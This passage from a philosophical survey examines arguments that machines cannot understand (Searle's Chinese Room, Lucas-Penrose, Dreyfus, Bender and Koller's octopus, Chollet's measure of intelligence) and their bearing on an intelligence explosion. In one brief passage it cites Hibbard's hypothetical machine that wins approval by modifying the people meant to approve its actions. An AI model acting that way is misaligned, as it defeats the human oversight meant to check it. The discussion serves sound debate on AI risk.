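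The step from the first claim to the second is weak. Later in the review, Searle compares an artificial brain to an artificial heart, which pumps blood although it has no muscle tissue. An artificial brain, he writes, would have to reproduce the real brain's causal powers, perhaps in a completely different material. New Savanna treats this as the real issue and does not find the point about interpretation relevant to it. The currents in a computer are as real as the blood in an artificial heart. If they had the causal powers Searle considers necessary, the machine would have a mind, whether or not anyone described it as computing. His first claim implies at most that computing would not be what gave the machine a mind.

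### Ones, zeros and walls

Searle had introduced the argument about observers in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A computer contains only physical states, which people treat as ones and zeros. For example, a circuit might output a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high voltage counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and engineers call the circuit an AND gate. If high voltage counts as 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the same circuit is an OR gate. Nothing in the circuit's physics makes either description the correct one.

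Searle also claimed that a wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules would match the program's structure. Block and Chalmers replied that a computer must also be disposed to behave differently if given different input. In WordStar, pressing a different key produces a different letter, but the wall has no comparable response. This reply works against the wall example but not the gate example, because the gate responds correctly to every input under both descriptions.

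The philosopher John Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, defends part of Searle's argument but thinks that "observer" is the wrong word. Whether a device is computing depends on whether people have already assigned ones and zeros to its physical states, not on whether anyone is watching it or what they think about it. He compares this to currency. Whether a central bank has given a piece of paper the status of money is an objective fact, although no chemist could discover it by examining the paper. On this view computers really compute, but computing is not intrinsic to them in the way that pumping blood is intrinsic to a heart.

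Preston's version is more plausible than Searle's, but it is less useful against Bostrom. If the designers' past decisions settle what a machine computes, it can go on computing after they have died. If someone wires a motor to the gate, the motor will start when both inputs are high, whatever anyone calls the gate. Searle agrees that the electrical events don't depend on observers, and their effects, including any harm to people, don't either.

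Searle reviewed Bostrom's book together with one by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who protested in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Floridi argued that information, like food, is neither independent of everyone nor merely a matter of interpretation. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal, but sand is never food. Searle replied that the information in books and computers still depends on conscious minds. The two largely agreed about machine understanding, however. Floridi wrote that digital systems cannot think or know anything, and that they outperform people at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". He worried about what such systems could do without understanding.

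### Harm without malice

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle was wrong because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. A self-driving car can injure people without being conscious, which is why Google worked so hard to make its cars safe. Computers that ran the world economy would be far more dangerous. Hibbard gives the example of a machine that could, without malice, gain approval for its actions by modifying the people who are supposed to approve them.

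MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) uses Searle's own example of Deep Blue to argue that people whose lives depended on beating it would care how well it played, not whether it was literally playing chess. The article also describes how defective code at the trading company Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Bostrom had written in his book that he assumed nothing about whether a superintelligence would be conscious. He added in a footnote that he thought Searle was wrong about machine intentionality, but that this seemed irrelevant to his concerns. MIRI points out that Searle's review mentions neither passage.

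Searle anticipated the objection. He asked why appropriate behaviour should not be enough, and answered that for many purposes it is, but that a maliciously motivated machine would need real malice. In *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), an online forum discussion of Searle's review, a member posting as "rgb" found the supporting argument unconvincing, because Searle compares human thinking with a spell-checker and then draws a conclusion about every possible computer. Even if the argument works, it is about malice, which Bostrom did not rely on. He feared a machine that was very good at achieving some goal and treated people as resources or obstacles. Searle might object to the word "goal", but a machine that only acted as if it had one would be just as dangerous to the people in its way.

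In The Hedgehog Review (2014), Ned O'Gorman, who studies communication, gave another reason not to be reassured by Searle's review. People already treat computers as if they had beliefs and desires, and O'Gorman considers this a greater danger than any future machine that really has them.

### A language model in the room

Searle died in September 2025, and writers still use his argument against AI. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) uses it to separate computation from human thought. The Nonzero newsletter's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models have fatally undermined Searle's argument, because they connect words to meanings in a way he thought no program could.

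A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which work like coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions. The article illustrates this with two dimensions, how deadly an animal is and how fast it is. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), which puts the rattlesnake about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. A real model develops its coordinates during training, and words with similar meanings end up close together. The article adds that some models can now also process images, so a person can point a phone at an apple and the model will identify it. This is its answer to a possible objection that the coordinates only relate words to other words.

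Searle had an answer to each of these points. The point about the phone's camera is a version of the robot reply, which he had answered in 1980. In 1999 he argued that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can. The man in the room could therefore run a language model with pencil and paper and still not understand the Chinese he wrote down. A model with 100 billion connection strengths needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word or part of a word. At ten seconds each, they would take him more than 60,000 years.

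So language models do not refute the argument. Nonzero assumes that the rule books in the room contain no map of meanings, but Searle put no limit on what the rules could include, so the books could contain one. Language models do make the systems reply more believable. Searle's rules are easy to imagine as a long list of questions and answers, and it seems absurd to say that a list understands hamburgers. It seems less absurd to say that the system understands them if the books contain a map that places hamburgers near sandwiches and far from tax returns, and the system uses that map to choose its words.

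The article proposes defining understanding as the use of information-processing structures comparable to those that human brains use when people understand something. Researchers can look for such structures in a machine. If critics say that understanding also requires experience, the article replies that we may never be able to tell whether a machine has experience. The article wrongly claims that Searle's 1980 paper never mentions consciousness; the paper mentions it in passing, though its argument does not depend on it. By 2010 Searle was saying that the Chinese Room showed that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". This claim covers awareness as well as meaning, and the original thought experiment does not directly support it.

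### A sentence the system cannot prove

Searle grants that a program could do everything a person does, but Penrose does not. He developed an argument that the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas had published in 1961, and defended it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument is based on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer could list everything that follows from them. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G(F) about whole numbers that is true exactly when F does not prove it:

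$G(F) \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{F does not prove } G(F)$

Lucas and Penrose argue from this to a conclusion about the mind:

1. Suppose that some sound formal system F proves everything a human mathematician could ever establish.
2. If F proved G(F), then G(F) would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood. Since F is sound, it does not prove G(F).
3. But G(F) is true exactly when F does not prove it, so G(F) is true.
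4. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and so knows that G(F) is true.
5. The mathematician has therefore established something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition.

Engineers could add G(F) to the system as a new axiom, but the enlarged system would have an unprovable sentence of its own, and so on without end. Penrose concludes that no program captures what mathematicians do when they see that something must be true.

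This kind of understanding is much closer to explanatory grasp than to what Searle had in mind. Penrose also connects it to awareness, because he thinks genuine understanding requires consciousness. He proposes that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looks for that process in quantum physics. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* treats that proposal as a separate issue and calls the argument from Gödel's theorem "a thoroughly dead horse".

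### How would we know that we are consistent?

Most critics object to the claim that the mathematician knows G(F) to be true. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this point in 1960. To go beyond what the machine can prove, the mathematician must know that F is consistent.

Most mathematicians are confident that they know ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But the F in the argument is supposed to capture everything a human could ever prove. Written out as a program, it might be billions of lines long, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it was consistent. People have been wrong about far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

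Penrose later tried to make the argument work without inspecting F. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of this version. Suppose that F captures my powers of reasoning. I know that I am sound, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F together with the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that G(F′) is true, although F′ cannot prove it.

This version depends on my knowing that I am sound, and Chalmers argued in the 1990s that such knowledge leads to a contradiction whether or not I am a machine. The sentence "I will never be certain that this sentence is true" illustrates the problem. If I became certain of it, it would be false, and I would be certain of a falsehood. So if I know that I am never certain of falsehoods, I can work out that I will never be certain of this sentence. But that is what the sentence says, so it is true, and now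 I am certain of it. Since the contradiction arises without any assumption about computers, the natural assumption to give up is that I know I am sound.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* discusses an objection named after the philosopher C. H. Whiteley. The objection uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradicting themselves, and can see that it is true. But it would be strange to infer that everyone else has a power of insight that Lucas lacks.

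The assumption of soundness also fits real AI systems badly. Language models make mistakes and correct some of them, as mathematicians do. Alan Turing said in a 1947 lecture that theorems like Gödel's come close to showing that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent, but set no limit on how intelligent a fallible one might be. Even a sound program can prove its Gödel sentence, G(F), by moving to a stronger system that has the consistency of F as an axiom. So the argument does not identify any theorem that no computer can prove. The proofs that AI systems have found are compatible with the argument, but they count against the broader idea that original mathematics requires an insight that computers lack.

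### Gödel's either-or

Gödel was more cautious about what his theorem implied. In a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof could ever solve, or both. He hoped and believed that people could in principle solve every such problem, which would make the mind more than a machine, but he did not claim to have proved it. He also accepted that a machine might exactly match our mathematical powers, as long as we could not prove that it did.

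In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion about Lucas's argument. He suggested that each of us may be a machine but unable to find out which one. Such a machine could prove a great deal about other programs, but it could not both recognise its own program and prove it consistent.

Neither of Gödel's alternatives rules out the machine that Good described. In his lecture, Gödel compared what minds and machines could do in principle, with unlimited time and no careless errors. A human mind might surpass every machine in that sense and still do worse than one on every problem that anyone lives long enough to attempt.

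## The view that stored knowledge is no substitute for perception, skill and experience

Some critics think computers lack understanding because they have no contact with the world. In their view, people understand hammers because they have seen, held and used them, and storing more facts about hammers is no substitute. Searle, by contrast, denied that a camera and mechanical legs would help a computer understand anything. Most of the other critics expect this lack of contact to affect what machines can do, so their claims are easier to test than his.

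### Which facts matter at a birthday party

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, while teaching at MIT. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory there, was convinced that a computer would acquire common sense once it had a few million facts about everyday objects and their uses. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls thinking that the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation.

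Suppose someone at a birthday party blows out the candles. The room is now darker and the cake is ready to cut, but the number of chairs hasn't changed. A program that keeps a description of the party has to determine which entries to update. Checking millions of facts after every event would take too long, and the program can skip the irrelevant ones only if it already has a way to identify them. This is a version of the frame problem in AI.

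Minsky proposed a structure called a "frame" to help programs pick out relevant facts. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a birthday party, and lists only the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party, which would require another frame, and so on without end. Early AI programs avoided this difficulty by working in "micro-worlds", simple artificial settings in which the programmers had decided beforehand what could matter. According to Dreyfus, nobody managed to extend those methods to everyday life.

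Dreyfus, drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thinks people avoid the problem because skill changes what they perceive. To someone who has learned their way around a city, the streets look different and the right turning stands out, so they don't look up a stored map. If a response works badly, they learn to tell similar situations apart more finely, which changes how the next one looks.

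In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described an experiment on this kind of skill. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played against a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He still more than held his own. This is good evidence that a master can see a strong move without consciously working it out. Kaplan's brain may still have been doing computation that didn't compete much with his arithmetic.

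Neural networks offer the best reply to Dreyfus, because they do not search a list of facts for the relevant ones. Training adjusts their connections until the features that matter have the most influence on the output. The Go program AlphaGo used a network to pick out a few promising moves from the look of the board. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had more sympathy for the school of AI that relied on statistics and took the brain as its model than for the one that relied on logic, but they argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it had similar needs and a similar body. A chair, for example, matters to people because their legs bend and get tired. Braga and Logan (2017) similarly argue in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* that AI systems have no goals or feelings and do not care about anything.

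The argument from needs is weaker than the argument against frames. A language model has no body, but it can learn from millions of descriptions what people use chairs for and when they want to sit down. It can also describe what should happen after the candles go out. The model has learned what matters to people second-hand, from writers who had bodies. This knowledge may be a poor guide in situations nobody has described, but it is far more than one would expect from Dreyfus's original argument.

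Some of Dreyfus's doubts about machines with bodies have also held up poorly. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his argument that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a robot arm built by Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 matches against human players, though it lost to all the advanced ones.

### The monkey in the tree

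Dreyfus thought a machine would need more than a body. In the 1980s, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting an internal model of the world. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, much as ants do. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then set out to build Cog, a humanoid robot that would speak and explore. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett blamed a shortage of graduate students and said the team had been progressing toward every goal, but more slowly than expected.

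Dreyfus thought the team had wrongly assumed that human intelligence is on a continuum with insect intelligence. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called this kind of mistake the first-step fallacy. Stuart Dreyfus compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Dreyfus (2012) applies the argument to the singularity in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, saying that early success in AI does not show that the last step is possible. He adds that people waiting for the singularity are hoping for eternal life in digital form. That may be true of some of them, but it has no bearing on whether machines will improve themselves.

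The monkey in Dreyfus's analogy gets higher with every branch, but that is no evidence that climbing will get it to the moon. A method that keeps working when the problem changes would be better evidence of progress. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists three systems that people had hailed as first steps: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3. Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside games, and Watson did not lead to general intelligence either. GPT-3's successors, which developers built largely by extending the same approach, now write software and prove theorems, so one of her three examples was a step towards much more capable machines. Dreyfus was right that early success does not guarantee further progress, but we cannot use his argument to predict which successes will lead further.

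### A pig in a pen

Mitchell took the phrase "barrier of meaning" from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered whether AI would ever crash through it. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in Artificial Intelligence* uses the phrase for the belief that humans actually understand the situations they encounter, while even the most advanced AI systems do not yet understand concepts in a humanlike way.

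*Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019) cites a series of strange mistakes as evidence that AI programs lack understanding. Mitchell's phone transcribed "the bareheaded man" as "the bear headed man", and Google Translate turned "I put the pig in the pen" into a French sentence about a writing instrument. In one experiment, researchers pasted a small elephant into a picture of a living room, and vision programs misidentified other objects in the room. Programs that played a video game better than people could no longer play it well when someone changed the background colour or moved the paddle.

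These examples are good evidence that the systems lacked explanatory grasp. A player who understands the game knows that the background colour makes no difference. But the argument weakens if later systems stop making such mistakes. Mitchell thought that bigger networks and more data were unlikely to be enough, and advised the field to step back from both. Companies instead pursued both, and the resulting language models translate the sentence about the pig correctly. She was also certain that forecasts of human-level AI by the mid-2020s would fall short. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president both said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Mitchell's forecast may still be right on a demanding definition of "human-level", but it no longer looks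 certain.

Mitchell's warning about language has lasted better. She quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers misled themselves by giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a routine "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Mitchell makes the same complaint about the names of tests. When machines beat people on a test called General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines said that they understood language better than people did. But some of these tests contained statistical clues that let a machine find the right answer without the skill the test was named after.

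### The octopus on the telegraph line

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text could not learn meaning, however much text it was given. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, so understanding a sentence means recovering the intention behind it. Intentions are usually about something outside language, such as a window that a speaker wants open. The system's training data contains the expressions but not the intentions behind them.

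They illustrate the argument with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable:

1. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies.
2. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to sound like B.
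3. A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it sends the sort of praise that B used to send.
4. A bear attacks. A has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus cannot help.

When Bender and Koller gave the last question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

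Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict that a system of this kind will eventually fail in a way that reveals its lack of understanding. That prediction now looks weak, because chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can suggest improvements to a catapult. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while the chatbots' training text includes countless descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. Bender and Koller could answer that the chatbot is still rearranging what people have written and doesn't know what a stick is. But this is a claim about meaning alone, and they can no longer point to a failure that would show it to be true.

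The argument also covers fewer systems than it once did. Bender and Koller explicitly limit it to systems trained only to predict text. They point out that the octopus in their thought experiment could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. A model trained on images as well as text can do that.

Training on feedback also gives models evidence about meaning. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model reads all the well-formed Java code on a large website but never sees what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller define a program's meaning as the way it turns inputs into outputs, so the model has seen only form. But real code often includes tests, which state what result a function should give for a particular input, so the text alone contains some information about meaning. Developers now also let models run the code they write and train them on the results,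 which gives the models evidence about what programs mean by Bender and Koller's definition. The evidence is weaker for ordinary language, because people's ratings of an answer show only roughly what they wanted.

### Predicting the next moment instead of the next word

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that machines should learn mainly from watching the world. He wants them to build "world models", which predict how a situation will change, especially in response to an action. A robot with a good world model could predict that a cup will fall if pushed off a table, without having to try it first. It could then compare several actions and choose the best. In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build such systems.

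To support this approach, he compared a child with a language model in early 2024. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 20 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes in total. The largest language models had been trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, about a fiftieth as much. The comparison exaggerates the importance of sight, because most of what the eyes take in repeats what they took in a moment earlier, and children born blind also acquire common sense.

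His other main argument concerns errors. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* reports on a 2026 paper that LeCun wrote with researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere. It says that the errors of models that predict one word after another grow exponentially with the length of the prediction. If each step has a probability e of going wrong beyond repair, the chance that n steps all go right is

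$(1-e)^n$

If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, the chance of making no errors is 37 percent over 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 over 1,000 steps. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that mistakes can't be corrected. Current models often detect a mistake and go back, or run a program and use the error message to fix it. With such corrections, a long answer can be more reliable than a short one.

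World models are a reply to critics such as Dreyfus, since they learn from sights and actions rather than from lists of facts. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had no data from. The tasks were simple, but the results show that a network can learn something useful about physical actions mostly by watching.

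LeCun does not deny that machines can surpass people. The 2026 paper proposes aiming for systems that can learn to do anything important better than humans, and judging them by how quickly and reliably they gain new abilities. If he is right, language models are the wrong route to very capable machines, but the singularity hypothesis could still be true of the systems that replace them.

### Skill that money can buy

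The AI researcher François Chollet also considers the ability to learn new skills more important than having them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn. A chess program doesn't need this ability, because its programmers can write in what they know or give it as many practice games as they can run. Chollet says developers can "buy" any level of skill in this way without making the program better at anything else.

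He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, his measure is

$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \dfrac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$

Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the information it gets from practice. Suppose two programs each start with 100 units of built-in chess knowledge and reach the same standard of play. One needs 900 units of practice and the other 99,900. The totals are 1,000 and 100,000, so the first program scores a hundred times higher on this task. If a programmer wrote 99,900 units of chess knowledge into a third program and gave it 100 units of practice, it would score as low as the second.

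Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond the practice. If the simplest program that handles the practice games would also handle the test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit, as would be the case for Good's "hollow victory" at chess.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates Chollet's measure of intelligence as the speed of learning divided by the experience and prior knowledge needed. Chollet's formula counts information rather than time, so a slow learner that needs few examples scores well. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful one and says that others may be valid too.

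Deciding what counts as priors is harder. Chollet wants a fair test to allow for knowledge that people are born with, such as the expectation that objects don't suddenly vanish, but not for inborn ways of learning, which he considers part of intelligence itself. It is unclear how to count a language model's training. If the training is experience, the model scores very badly, because it has read trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps tens of millions. If the training is more like evolution, the model may score quite well, because all that counts is how quickly the finished model learns a new task from a few examples. Chollet admits that the line between inborn knowledge and inborn ways of learning is subjective. He can reply that genes carry very little information about the world compared with a library, which is a good reason to treat most of the training as experience.

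Chollet's view of current AI has shifted. In 2024 he argued on the podcast Mindscape that language models would never be truly intelligent. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, still says that training on ever more data has "plateaued on true generalization". But that year, in remarks that Willison quotes, he accepted that a system that passes his first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, shows some ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He has also written that to understand a concept, people must in some way invent it themselves, which is close to Zagzebski's view that understanding must be first-hand.

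Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement on his newest test, ARC-AGI-3, would be real progress towards AGI. The test came out in March 2026, and by September the best score under the standard conditions had risen from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent. But the test does not measure everything in his definition. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that it compares the number of actions a model takes in an unfamiliar game with the number a person takes. It does not account for how much data the model learned from beforehand, so a high score shows efficient learning in the game but not over the model's whole history.

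Good and Chollet also measure different things. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers only what the machine can do, however many examples it needed to learn from, while Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns. If a company can make a machine skilled at designing AI by training it on enough examples, inefficient learning need not stop the intelligence explosion. Chollet's measure matters most for problems unlike any that people have already solved, because there are no similar solutions to learn from.

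### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet argued against the intelligence explosion in a November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He thinks intelligence is always specific to a particular situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is adapted to controlling hands and a moving head. Children who grow up without human contact never develop normal human abilities. On this view, most human intelligence is stored in books, tools and institutions, and a better brain on its own would change little. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces a summary in which Chollet says that people's environment, not their brains, is currently the bottleneck.

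Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He grants that the part of the brain that controls movement might never adapt to eight arms, but says people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to fly aircraft, or write software that learned to do it for them. Children have always grown up among other people, so evolution did not select for brains that could develop without them. He argues that this doesn't show engineers couldn't build such a mind, any more than the lack of steel bones in animals shows that engineers couldn't build a steel skeleton.

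Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers with a coin that may be biased. A rule due to Laplace says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

$\dfrac{M+1}{M+N+2}$

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads on the next toss from the tosses so far. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6. The rule would be useless if every possible sequence of tosses were equally likely, because a thousand heads would be followed by tails as often as by heads. In the actual world, a coin that has come up heads a thousand times will probably do so again. The rule therefore works for coins of any bias, while a rule that always gives 73 percent works for only one. A person is more general still and would also notice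 a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a method that works in every conceivable universe, but an intelligence explosion needs only one that works widely in ours.

The same reply applies to LeCun's 2026 paper, which uses the theorem against the idea of general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected that similar arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence.

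Yudkowsky's best example of learning without accumulated human culture is Go. The first AlphaGo learned from a large store of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the problems people solve in general, but they differ in at least one large practical way, because nobody can learn medicine, for example, by practising against themselves millions of times.

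Chollet's remaining argument is about growth. In an interview published as AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves, but says that improving one part soon makes another the bottleneck. In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he maintains that scientific progress has been linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. These claims face the same difficulties as Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and linear progress.

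### Experiments that take their time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, sees the world itself as the main bottleneck. In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, he imagines that a machine more intelligent than any human appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He asks what would happen the next day and answers, "not much". Enthusiasts expect the machine to solve protein folding in a few hours, order some proteins by email and have advanced nanotechnology within days. Kelly calls the belief behind this expectation, that thought alone can solve problems, "thinkism".

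Kelly argues that no amount of thinking about the existing literature will reveal how cells age, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, and cells grow at their own speed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Kelly also anticipates the reply that a machine could simulate its experiments. He answers that researchers have to check a simulation against the real thing, which also takes time.

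Protein folding has since become a test case. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory methods. It did no experiments of its own, so thinkism worked better here than Kelly expected. But AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over half a century. A reader of Kelly's essay similarly called simulations of economies and living things a shortcut to new understanding that won't cover everything.

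Intelligence can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, and each test takes a month. Testing the compounds one at a time would take about 43 years on average. If the compounds don't interfere with one another, a cleverer researcher can test half of them together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, and finish in ten months. An even cleverer researcher can number the compounds in binary and test ten mixtures at the same time, one for each digit, each containing the compounds with a 1 in that place. The pattern of results identifies the right compound after one month, the minimum for any researcher because a single test takes that long.

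Slow experiments, like other bottlenecks, are mainly an argument against a singularity that takes days, and Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would probably speed up discovery a great deal. His argument is weakest for AI research, where most experiments are computer programs. Training runs take time too, but faster chips shorten them, and biologists have no comparable way to speed up a living cell.

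### Setting knowledge aside

A contemplative tradition goes further than these critics by treating knowledge as an obstacle. The spiritual teacher Jiddu Krishnamurti held that thought is a response of memory and therefore always old, and that insight comes only when the mind is free of what it already knows. He discussed this for many years with the physicist David Bohm. In *Wholeness and the Implicate Order* (1980), Bohm described thought as basically mechanical and said that seeing whether a thought is relevant requires an intelligence that is not mechanical. Dreyfus had also considered relevance the hardest problem for machines, though for different reasons.

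Martin LeFevre applied a similar view to AI in a column for Scoop in November 2025. He had asked why true intelligence is so rare in human beings, and an AI system answered within seconds. LeFevre found parts of the answer reasonable but thought it missed the point, because he had wanted people to stay with the question. He writes that insight is more than a new connection between things already known, and that it comes from stillness and silence, "which AI will never have".

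People who have had sudden insights often describe something like setting their knowledge aside. The mathematician Henri Poincaré found the key to a problem as he stepped onto a bus, when he was not thinking about mathematics. But he stressed that such moments come only after long conscious work, so he needed the knowledge he had set aside. LeFevre partly agrees, since he wants people to set scientific and practical knowledge aside only temporarily and would make AI its main repository.

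In one sense, machines can set knowledge aside more completely than people can. AlphaGo Zero's designers removed every human game from its training, and it played better than its predecessor. LeFevre could reply that AlphaGo Zero was neither still nor aware, and that he had never been talking about winning games.

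## Whether an intelligence explosion needs machines that understand

AlphaGo Zero became far better at Go than any human without, as far as anyone knows, being aware of a single move. In an intelligence explosion, machines would have to get better at designing AI. A critic who says that they will never understand anything has to explain why that would stop them, and faces a dilemma:

1. A lack of understanding either limits what a machine can do or it doesn't.
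2. If it doesn't, the machine can do everything the loop requires, including designing its successor.
3. If it does, the machine will fail at something that a system with understanding could do, and people can look for the failure.

The self-improvement loop could run if Searle is right, but we should expect failures if Penrose is right or if machines lack explanatory grasp. In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett defends the general principle that thinking, whatever it is, should have observable effects.

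Critics can still answer the dilemma, because a failure can be real but hard to find. If a machine had poor judgement about which research was worth doing, the evidence might take ten years to appear. *Understanding Is a Process* recommends a series of tests covering different dimensions of understanding, but even a long series might miss such a weakness.

In his 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers also argues that even if intelligence requires understanding, machines might acquire it. Copying the brain or repeating what evolution did should produce machines that understand as well as people do, and those machines could then build others that understand more. He adds that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, engineers could supply them by building robots that live among other intelligent systems. A critic therefore has to show both that designing AI takes understanding and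 that machines cannot have it. Penrose defends both claims, while Searle defends only the second and limits it to what machines can get from running a program.

### A capacity that builds more of itself

In his original paper, Chalmers points out that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He then restates the argument without using the word "intelligence". He starts with some capacity G, such as skill at programming, and writes G′ for the ability to create systems that have G. If the best programmer that a system could build has a skill of 120, the system's G′ is 120. G amplifies itself if people can build a system with more of it than they have, and if, for any two systems a and b in the series that follows,

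$\text{when } G(a) > G(b), \qquad \dfrac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \dfrac{G(a)}{G(b)}$

If the first machine is 10 percent better at programming than its makers, each generation can be at least 10 percent better than the one before. The formula includes nothing about what the machines understand.

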